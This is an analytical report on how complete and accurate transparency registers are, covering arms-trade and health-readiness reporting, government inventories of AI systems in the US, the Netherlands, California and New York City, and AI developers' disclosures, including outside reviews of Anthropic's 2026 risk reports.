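Members may exclude commercially sensitive or national security information from their reports. Of the 50 governments with public reports for 2024, 15 indicated that they had withheld something. At least five of them, including Poland and the Netherlands, left out information about weapons for Ukraine.

The United Kingdom counts as fully compliant because it has filed every report it owed. But it reported no arms imports for 2015–2021, although it was one of the ten largest importers of small arms in the late 2010s. It first reported small arms imports for 2024.

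The ATT Monitor, a research project that reviews the reports each year, has a stricter test than whether a government filed. To count as "meaningfully transparent", a report must:

- be public
- separate the different types of weapon
- name the countries that bought or supplied them
- distinguish authorised transfers from actual ones
- give the number of items or their value

Only 26 members passed for 2024, or 23% of those due to report, according to the United Nations' press event transcript, *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* (2026). Project researcher Alexandra Marksteiner compared this with "almost half of reports" for 2015. If she meant reports filed, the comparable share for 2024 is 34%, so the decline is smaller than the 23% figure suggests. Some reporting also improved, with more members than in the previous year separating weapon types and distinguishing authorised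 from actual transfers, according to Control Arms' *Agenda Item 6* (2026), a statement to the treaty's conference.

The growth in restricted reports has reduced public access more than the decline in reporting has. About 80% of the reports due for 2015 were public, but only 48% of those due for 2024 were. For 2022, when the treaty and the register received almost the same number of reports, only about 54 treaty reports were public, compared with all 79 register returns.

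Secrecy about arms sales can't fully explain why governments restrict their treaty reports. Ten governments, including Brazil, China and Slovakia, restricted their 2024 treaty reports but filed public returns with the UN register for the same year. Stohl and Bramlett suggest that some may want to hide their small arms exports, which they must report under the treaty but can omit from the register. That could explain China's choice, since its register return covered only major weapons, but not Brazil's or Slovakia's, since both published their small arms exports in the register.

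### One report for two schemes

Members allowed UNODA to reuse 39% of their treaty reports for 2021, and 59% of those for 2025, as returns to the UN register. Conversely, Canada, Greece, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom submitted their UN register returns as their treaty reports for 2024.

Up to 41 of the 72 register returns for 2025 could therefore have been reused treaty reports. A group of UN experts found that reusing these reports had increased reporting from Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, where few governments had filed in the 2010s. More returns could easily be added, since 14 UN members had filed a treaty report for 2024 but no register return by October 2025.

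Filing the same report twice is convenient, but the two copies will agree even when both are wrong. If a government prepares two reports separately, a contradiction between them can reveal a mistake.

### Self-assessments and outside evaluations of outbreak readiness

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, require governments to report each year on their ability to detect and control outbreaks. Officials grade areas such as laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency planning. Only 60 countries reported in 2014, but 184 did in 2021. Reporting was already mandatory in 2014, so the duty alone can't explain the increase. The Ebola epidemic in West Africa and then COVID-19 may have persuaded governments to take reporting more seriously.

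Outside checks for Ebola also found errors in the self-assessments. *Joint External Evaluation* (Bell, Tappero and colleagues, 2017) describes missions that WHO sent in 2015 to countries the disease might reach. In WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, 84% of the countries assessed had reported emergency plans for ports, airports and border crossings, but the missions found such plans in only 30%. All had reported a committee to coordinate parts of government, but the missions found one in only 25%. The missions used a checklist designed for Ebola, so they may have applied a different standard from the self-assessments.

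WHO and its partners introduced regular outside evaluations the following year. A government first volunteers and grades itself on the evaluators' form. Eight to twelve foreign experts then visit for about a week, discuss 19 subjects with local officials and see some facilities. The experts and officials agree on scores from 1 to 5, and WHO publishes the report.

Early comparisons found a large gap between countries' self-assessments and outside evaluations. *Measuring Global Health Security* (Tsai and Katz) compared the two for 32 countries in the same year and found that the outside scores were consistently 1 to 1.5 points lower on a five-point scale. *Is countries’ transparency associated with gaps between countries’ self and external evaluations* (Tsai and Turbat, 2020) found a gap of the same size with outside scores from 74 countries.

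The largest comparison is by Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity*. The authors, all WHO staff, found 108 cases in which a country had both assessments in the same year, covering 93 countries between 2016 and 2023. They matched questions on the same subject, which gave 1,445 pairs of scores, and converted each level on the five-level scale into 20 points out of 100. Self-scores were 13 points higher on average, or about two-thirds of a level. The gap narrowed over time:

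| Period | Outside evaluations | Average amount by which self-scores were higher |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 52 | 20 points |
| 2018–20 | 31 | 8 points |
| Mid-2022 to 2023 | 22 | 6 points |

Three more evaluations took place during the pandemic, too few to give a reliable average. In the latest period, the difference was not statistically significant for 25 of the 28 matched questions. This is limited evidence of agreement, because with only 22 evaluations a real difference on one question could easily go undetected.

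Even inflated self-scores contain useful information. *An ecological study on the association between International Health Regulations* found correlations of 0.51 to 0.79 between matched self-scores and outside scores, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern. Countries that rated themselves highly therefore tended to receive higher outside scores, even if those scores were lower than their self-scores.

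### Did the visits make governments more accurate?

Part of the original gap came from the forms. Until 2018, the self-assessment recorded the percentage of requirements a country had met, while the evaluators placed it on one of five levels. A country could meet most requirements and still lack one it needed for a high level. WHO later gave both forms the same scale and more similar questions. *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities* (Razavi, Collins and colleagues, 2021) compared 2018 versions of the forms. Of the 24 self-assessment questions, 13 matched the evaluators' questions directly. Another ten were close matches, but the evaluators tended to ask for more detail, so a high score was easier to earn on the self-assessment.

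Governments may also have become more careful once experts started visiting. Tsai and Turbat found that self-scores fell on every subject between 2016 and 2017, soon after the visits began. Officials may have feared that the experts would contradict them, or they may have learned from the visits what each score meant. Funding cuts could also have reduced some countries' actual readiness. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare changes in self-scores between countries that expected a visit and similar countries that didn't.

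There is little sign that less open governments exaggerated more. Tsai and Turbat expected smaller gaps in countries with stronger civil liberties, but found no clear relationship after accounting for development. More developed countries had about three times the odds of a large gap, which Tsai and Turbat attribute mainly to different interpretations of the questions. That pattern is also doubtful, because Bishowkarma and colleagues found an average gap of 11 points in both low-income and high-income countries, and 17 in lower-middle-income ones.

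Another limitation is which countries were evaluated. According to *Governing and Measuring Health Security*, more than 100 countries, mostly low- and middle-income, had completed an outside evaluation by 2021. In Bishowkarma and colleagues' sample, 56 of the 108 evaluations were in Africa and only two were in the Americas. A government that invites experts may be more honest than one that doesn't. It may also have a reason to accept low scores, because donors use the reports to find gaps they could help fill.

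The outside scores don't establish a country's true readiness either. The evaluators start from the government's self-assessment and negotiate the scores with its officials, so the two assessments can share mistakes. Bishowkarma and colleagues say there is no gold standard for measuring readiness, and earlier studies found no clear link between either set of scores and how countries fared against COVID-19. The visits are better evidence about things an expert can look for, such as whether an emergency plan exists.

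### What each remedy changes

The ratings below are judgements from this evidence, which comes from two very different subjects.

| | Legal duty to report | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Probably a modest increase among members | No clear effect |
| Completeness | Little visible effect | Can reveal missing evidence |
| Accuracy | No demonstrated effect | Exposes some inflated claims and may discourage others |
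| Public access | Can fall if members may restrict reports | Improves when evaluators publish their findings |

Both remedies have so far depended on governments' consent, which limits coverage. The United States and Russia are not members of the Arms Trade Treaty, and neither are many of the largest arms importers. The ATT Monitor counted about 500,000 major weapons in exporters' public reports for 2024 but only about 30,000 in importers' reports. It attributed the difference to the many large importers outside the treaty, which have no duty under it to report what they bought.

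## Government registers of AI systems in use

Several governments now require their own agencies to list the AI they use. A government can give its agencies orders and audit them, which the UN can't do to its members, so these registers ought to be more complete than the UN registries. Where researchers have counted, most agencies do file. But each agency usually decides which of its systems qualify for listing, and many of the known gaps come from those decisions.

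### The US federal inventory

US federal agencies report their AI uses each year to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. Each entry describes a "use case", meaning one purpose for which an agency uses AI or plans to use it.

The best independent check dates from 2023, when the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined the lists of 20 agencies. Only five agencies gave comprehensive information about every use. The other 15 lists were incomplete or inaccurate in places. Some lacked required details, and two included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI, according to the trade news site MeriTalk.

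In GAO's breakdown of 1,241 entries, 228 described systems in production and 516 described plans. Another 346 (28%) had no known stage of development, so a reader could not tell whether those systems were in use. These figures measure the quality of the entries agencies made, not the number of systems they left out.

The newest inventory is about three times as long. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 in 2024. OMB published the inventory on 14 April 2026, and agencies had deployed or piloted half of the uses (1,818), according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The inventory was late, as internal guidance obtained by FedScoop, a government technology news site, had set a deadline of 2 December 2025 for agencies to post their lists, though an earlier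 deadline in the same process fell during a government shutdown.

Some of the growth probably comes from better reporting. NASA listed 425 uses, a rise of roughly 2,260%, which implies that it listed only 18 the year before. It is unlikely to have begun 400 AI projects in a year. NASA accounts for 22% of the government's additional entries, and without it the increase would have been 83%. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that the overall rise probably reflected both better reporting and new uses, and she also cited NASA as a factor.

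More agencies are taking part, but the newcomers are small or midsize. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts 21 agencies in 2023 and 41 in 2025. Both totals include 13 large agencies, while the number of midsize agencies rose from eight to 17 and the number of small ones from none to 11. OMB's total of 56 is higher, perhaps because it includes agencies that filed without describing any individual use.

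OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also exempts the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community. It lets agencies report common commercial AI products together, on the grounds that listing every instance would be impracticable. An agency must still certify that it has such uses, but a chatbot on every employee's computer might not get its own entry. As more AI is built into ordinary office software, the itemised list could cover a shrinking share of what agencies use, much as licensed production keeps weapons out of the UN arms register.

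Agencies also differ widely in how many of their AI uses they disclose as "high-impact", a label for uses that must meet minimum risk management standards. Some of that variation surely reflects differences in their work, as between a police agency and a weather service. But the label also brings extra duties, which gives officials a reason to avoid it.

### The Netherlands: 5% of what?

The Dutch government introduced its Algorithm Register after a childcare benefits scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud. Algorithms had played a central part in picking out suspects (DutchNews, *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk*, 2024).

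In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they were using or had used. They named 433, but only 5% of these, or about 22, were in the register (*Focus on AI in central government*, 2024).

The 5% is a fair measure of how much of the government's AI a citizen could have found in the register, but not of how many organisations broke the rules, because, as DataGuidance's *Netherlands* points out, not every system has to be registered. Of the 433 systems, 167 were experiments and only 120 were in regular use. Even if all 22 registered systems were among those 120, the register would have contained only 18% of them.

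The Court's own total also depends on self-reporting. The organisations told the auditors about some 400 systems that they had not put in the public register, so secrecy can't be the main reason those entries were missing. They disclosed more when an auditor asked them directly than they did under a standing request to register. The total is still incomplete because the auditors left out military and intelligence systems and employees' ad hoc use of tools such as ChatGPT, according to NL Times (2024).

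Whether an organisation must register a system depends largely on the system's risk, which the organisation assesses itself. The Court concluded that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. For more than half of the systems, organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks, so they could hardly know whether those systems belonged in the register.

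The United Kingdom has a similar problem with its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form on which public bodies describe algorithmic tools that influence decisions about people or deal with them directly. The government made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025. In a 2023 National Audit Office survey, 87 public bodies had reported 74 AI uses already in operation. The two figures don't cover the same tools, because the standard includes some algorithms that are not AI and omits much internal software, but the records clearly lagged well behind actual use.

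### California: a 97% response rate and no systems

California's register is the most instructive because almost every agency responded and the result was still wrong. A 2023 state law requires a yearly inventory of "high-risk automated decision systems". It defines these as systems that "assist or replace" discretionary human decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, including those on housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice.

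For its first inventory of high-risk automated decision systems, the California Department of Technology contacted 204 agencies and sent them weekly reminders. According to its report, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), 198 agencies replied and none reported a high-risk system. No UN registry has come close to that 97% participation rate.

The news site CalMatters (2025) quickly found reasons to doubt this. The state's prison department scores most inmates on their likelihood of reoffending, and there have been reports of racial bias in one of its tools, COMPAS. The employment department used Thomson Reuters software to score unemployment claims for fraud, and over the 2020 Christmas holidays it paused payments to 1.1 million people. A state analysis later confirmed that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate. The employment department would not tell CalMatters whether it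 still used the software, because it treats its fraud checks as confidential.

Jonathan Porat, the technology department's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that his department relied on what agencies told it: "I only know what they report back up to us." Even when the department knew of a contract, it did not know whether or how the agency was using the product. It published what it received, as the UN did with Kuwait's nil report.

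The second inventory came out in June 2026. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists six systems in use:

- COMPAS, which helps staff choose rehabilitation programmes for prisoners
- a risk score based on criminal records, which can bar prisoners from some re-entry programmes
- a tool that recommends penalties for parole violations and whether to end a person's parole
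- Proctorio, which flags possible cheating in online exams at California State University
- Turnitin's detector of AI-written coursework, also at the university
- the Thomson Reuters fraud software

The inventory also includes a tool in development that checks cannabis packaging, and an abandoned trial in which a university campus used a customised chatbot to screen job applications.

Both reports contain the same legal definition, so a change in the law can't explain the increase from zero to six. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) notes that the prison department had used COMPAS for at least a decade. By the state's own later classification, the first inventory, which listed no high-risk systems, wrongly omitted at least one and probably several.

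The technology department attributed the better result to a closer review of agencies' answers, including meetings about their systems. But its report describes follow-up interviews only with agencies that had declared a high-risk system. Such interviews can help remove incorrect entries, but they won't find systems that agencies never mentioned. Six agencies withdrew seven systems during the review, and four agencies had entries in the final inventory. The other 165 agencies that answered the survey apparently reported nothing and had no interview.

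Most of the withdrawals look reasonable. The transport department had listed two research tools that affect no individual, and a science museum had listed a camera system whose automated features were switched off. But the agencies' explanations share so much wording that some reveal little. The finance department's explanation for withdrawing its "Legislative Bill Analysis" tool repeats the terms of the definition without describing what the tool does, so readers have to trust the department's judgement and that of the technology department, which agreed.

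### When "nothing to report" is true but misleading

California's first report of no high-risk systems was wrong about COMPAS, because the law plainly covers scores that assist criminal justice decisions. An agency can also mislead readers with a correct answer. The 2026 report treats tax as outside the six areas listed in the law. But the law's use of "including" suggests that the six are examples, and the inventory has an entry on cannabis licensing, which isn't one of them either. Under the report's reading, a tax agency could score every return for fraud and truthfully report no high-risk systems. A taxpayer who saw the agency's answer would reasonably conclude that no algorithm had picked out their return.

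Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools each year for racial and gender bias. The law covers private employers as well as city agencies. Employers must notify candidates and post a summary of the audit results on their websites, but there is no central register of these summaries.

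An employer's tool falls under the city's rules only if the employer does one of three things with its output:

- relies on it alone
- gives it more weight than any other single criterion
- uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a human decision

Suppose two employers buy the same program for scoring job applications. One gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and interviews and experience 30% each, so it must commission an audit. The other gives the score 30%, and interviews and experience 35% each, so the law doesn't apply. A low score could still keep a candidate from getting the job at either company, but the second employer can honestly say that it uses no tool covered by the law.

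### What New York employers posted

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested how the law worked in practice. In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to half an hour each. The researchers found 18 audit reports, including two that employers supplied when contacted, and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (5%) had posted an audit.

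The 5% is not a compliance rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of them use a tool that the law covers. Compliance was 100% if only 14 of the 267 did, and about 10% if half did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that a missing audit might mean an employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere.

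The pressure to disclose that Grossman and Milgrom described has little force here because an employer's silence can always be explained innocently. Publishing an audit that shows one group doing much worse than another, meanwhile, could help a rejected candidate sue. Auditors interviewed for a related study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

Later searches turned up more audits, though still few for a city of New York's size. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address, so the old results survived only if someone had saved a copy.

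The posted audits were often incomplete. In 86% of them, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer first used the tool, which the law requires. A few were almost worthless as evidence, including some in which the auditor tested the tool with randomly generated scores instead of data from real applicants.

Missing information about applicants is a subtler problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditors did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out when calculating the impact ratio, the main result of an audit. This ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, and American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

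Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far this could change the results. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants were selected, and *x* applicants of unknown background might all belong to that group, its true selection rate lies between two limits:

s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose a tool selects half of the men and 40 of 100 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.8. If another 25 applicants didn't state their sex and all were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 32% (40/125) to 52% (65/125), depending on how many of them the tool selected. With the men's rate still at 50%, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.04.

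Under this assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in audits that gave the number of unknown applicants. The assumption is extreme, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

### The inspectors' record

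The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can seek fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day. New York's state comptroller audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

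The department relied on complaints to find other violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. Job seekers would have struggled to complain anyway, because they usually can't see which tool an employer used or how much weight the employer gave its score.

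The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. A demonstration could show how an employer uses a score, which a posted audit doesn't. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicted more aggressive enforcement from the department in November 2026, citing more money and staff, but the prediction was about the department's work in general.

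New York City keeps a separate yearly list of the algorithms its own agencies use. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation (2026) reported that a record number of agencies had disclosed a record number of tools for 2025. In August 2026, a report by the comptroller on the city's AI governance criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State (2026). The record count could reflect more openness or more algorithms, and the city has no independent total that would distinguish between them.

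### Exempt systems and missing systems

An agency that leaves out an exempt system has followed the rules, so the omission shouldn't count against the completeness of its return. But it still reduces how much of the government's AI the public can see. Suppose a government has 1,000 AI systems, 400 of them in exempt defence and intelligence bodies, and the other agencies list 480 of their 600. The returns are 80% complete, but the register lists only 48% of the government's systems.

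| Register | Left out under the rules | Missing or faulty despite the rules |
|---|---|---|
| US federal inventory | Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community; individual entries for common commercial AI | Gaps or errors in 15 of 20 lists in 2023; number of unlisted systems unknown |
| Dutch Algorithm Register | Systems that organisations don't have to register | An unknown part of the 95% of systems that were not in the register |
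| California inventory | Courts, the legislature, the University of California, local governments and school districts | COMPAS, and probably other systems, in the first inventory |
| New York City hiring law | Tools whose scores carry too little weight | Unknown, because employers decide whether the law applies |

Exemptions are easier to account for when they cover named bodies. Readers of the American inventory can learn that it excludes the Defense Department, though not how many systems the department has. Exemptions that depend on a system's risk or on how much weight its score carries are harder to account for, because the agency or employer applies them in private. When no system is listed, an outsider can't tell whether one is exempt, should have been listed or doesn't exist.

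The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides for an EU-wide database in which suppliers register high-risk AI systems and public authorities register their use of them. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for defence or national security, and entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't read. But suppliers must also register a system that falls into one of the Act's high-risk areas if they conclude that it isn't high-risk, so regulators and the public can see which products suppliers have claimed an exemption for.

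The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest, and dropping the requirement to register systems that suppliers consider exempt. Dropping the requirement would save suppliers some paperwork, but outsiders would be unable to tell whether an unlisted system was considered exempt or was one that a supplier had failed to register.

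## What AI developers disclose about the models they deploy

An agency that buys an AI system can describe what it uses the system for, but usually only the developer knows how the underlying model was trained, how it performed in safety tests and how many people use it. Researchers have repeatedly scored how much developers publish about this. Checks on whether what they publish is true are much rarer, and some of the most detailed concern a single company, Anthropic.

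### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 of the companies that make them on 100 indicators, each covering one item a company could disclose. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model, 30 the model and its tests, and 36 its distribution and use. For example, a company can earn credit by disclosing its five largest government contracts for the model, or how much computing power the final training run took.

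The researchers asked 23 companies for reports and scored 13 of them. Seven of those 13 sent a report. If none of the ten unscored companies did, the participation rate was 30%. For the other six scored companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers gathered the information themselves by searching with AI agents and reviewing each result by hand. A developer can therefore get a score without filing a report, whereas a UN registry has a blank entry for a government that files nothing.

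The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78, which raised the overall average considerably. The other ten companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, averaged about 30.

| Edition | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 54 | Researchers' search of public sources on 10 companies |
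| 2024 | 58 | 85 | Reports from 14 companies |
| 2025 | 41 | 95 | Reports from 7 companies, researchers' search for 6 |

The changes in the average score are hard to interpret. In 2024, companies could earn points with information they had never published, and on average they did so on 16.6 indicators each. For 2025, the researchers rewrote the indicators and added new companies, so part of the fall may come from these changes. But the scores of companies assessed in both years changed by very different amounts. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5 and Google 6, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Some companies also stopped disclosing certain information. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

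Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use. Training data carries legal risk as well as commercial value, and Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. The missing information on use and effects matters most for a register of deployments, because it concerns where the models are used and what they do there.

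Developers disclose more about tests of their models' abilities and risks, but seldom in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had been trained on the answer.

Five of the largest developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. That would put much less pressure on them to disclose than Grossman's and Milgrom's theory describes, in which readers suspect the worst about anything a company leaves out. The three top scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, which may be better placed than the public to demand answers.

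Developers publish even less about the safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents in six categories: legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation, and safety. It found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. A safety report on the underlying model can't replace this information, because an agent can take actions, such as spending money or deleting files, that a chatbot built on the same model can't.

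### What a high score leaves open

These indexes measure how complete disclosures are, so a company that invented its energy figures would earn the same point as one that measured them. Even an honest figure can be nearly useless. AI21 Labs, for example, put the carbon emissions from its training at between 2 and 300 tonnes.

The same limit applies to scorecards for voluntary commitments. In 2023, leading developers made eight commitments to the White House, including commitments to outside testing and protecting their models from theft. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, 11 of the 16 scored zero.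 Those companies may well guard their weights closely without disclosing it, so the zeros don't show that their security is poor.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks describing what level of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would keep their models below it. Twenty companies eventually signed, and 12 had published a framework by 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded those 12 on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and gave scores between 8% and 35%. The grades measure the quality of the written frameworks, not whether the companies follow them.

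### The Hiroshima reports

The closest thing to a voluntary international registry of AI developers is based on a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, produced the code in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025 and publishes the reports online.

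The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* follows the code's 11 actions, with questions about an organisation's policies and practices for assessing and managing risks, handling incidents and sharing information. A company could fully describe its incident procedure without listing any incidents. An entry in the UN arms register gives a number of tanks, which the buyer's return can contradict, but hardly anyone outside a company can contradict its account of an internal procedure.

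Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists thirteen companies that pledged in advance to report: Amazon, Anthropic, Fujitsu, Google, KDDI, Microsoft, NEC, NTT, OpenAI, Preferred Networks, Rakuten, Salesforce and SoftBank. An OECD press release carried by Zawya, *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025), names seven of them among those that filed: Anthropic, Fujitsu, Google, Microsoft, NTT, OpenAI and Salesforce. Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba are on neither list. IBM, the most transparent company in the Stanford-led index, is also on neither, so absence from the lists is poor evidence of secrecy.

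The OECD published 19 reports in the first batch, according to its *A milestone in international AI transparency*. Perset and Fialho Esposito, who analysed the answers for the OECD, counted 20 organisations, and the OECD's website now gives 25 for the first round. None of these numbers gives a participation rate, because any organisation may file and nobody has listed those that should. The UN can calculate a rate by dividing its returns by its 193 members, but a reader of the Hiroshima reports has to choose the denominator. Of the 13 developers in the transparency index, for example, only four (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) were among the companies that pledged.

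The filers also include advisory, research and educational institutions, each counted as one filer, just as OpenAI is. In May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the form to attract more participants, especially small and medium-sized firms (OECD, 2026). Their reports could be useful, but they would add filers without covering much more of the world's AI use, as the nil reports did for military spending.

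The OECD's analysis of the first round found that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate their systems. This finding is based on the organisations' own answers, so it is better evidence of what developers consider good practice than of what they do. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the OECD does not endorse or certify organisations by listing them as participants.

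Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026), in an analysis for Brookings, found that companies benefited both internally and externally from preparing a report. Some BWC delegations described a similar benefit, which gives organisations a reason to file even if few people read the report. Meltzer and colleagues also noted that the form allows a lot of flexibility. This makes filing easier for very different organisations, but their answers are harder to compare.

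### Checking Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes periodic reports on whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed parts of the first two, from February and August 2026.

In the February report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development, and cited a survey of its staff. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one, which is the same mistake as treating a government's silence as a nil report. METR still accepted the conclusion, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. The conclusion was probably right, but readers who had only the report had no good reason to believe it.

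Anthropic's 186-page August report contains admissions that the company could have kept to itself. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous uses, and revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological risks. Its own staff had not previously known about the gap, so a review of the earlier report's reasoning would probably not have found it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought better of the company for revealing so much, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

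A review can establish only as much as the reviewers' access allows. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. They could check whether the report's argument was coherent, but not whether its facts were correct. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

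METR had much more information for the section on automated R&D. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff. METR could also read the private version of the risk report and compare it with the public one.

The public and private versions differed on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. According to Brinsa, the public version said that AI had sped it up considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and criticised the public wording for understating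 the speed-up.

The public sentence may have been true, since 1.97 is less than 2 and Anthropic believed its estimate was, if anything, too high. In the report, Anthropic also conceded that it was less confident than before, according to SiliconANGLE. But a reader could reasonably have thought the speed-up was 1.3 or 1.5. The public sentence resembles an agency's correct but uninformative answer that it has no "high-risk" systems.

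### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

The factor of 2 matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework in which the company sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, the July 2026 version has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to its research.
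- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI doing the research, not to more computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic sets its own threshold for automated R&D, measures itself against it and can change it. The table of contents of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold" for automated R&D among the changes since the previous report.

In August, Anthropic reported that it had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had crossed it by November. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10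 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

Part of this disagreement comes from the wording "observe or expect," which lets a company meet the threshold through a forecast that outsiders can't see. The measurements are also too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its main analysis of benchmark scores, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about as well. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later increase look larger than it was.

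Outsiders would have found the acceleration in AI progress harder to detect from released models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of released models were compatible with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that the scores of internal models rule this out. A developer may use a model in its own research for months before the public hears of it, or never release it at all. A register that lists only released models would miss this internal use.

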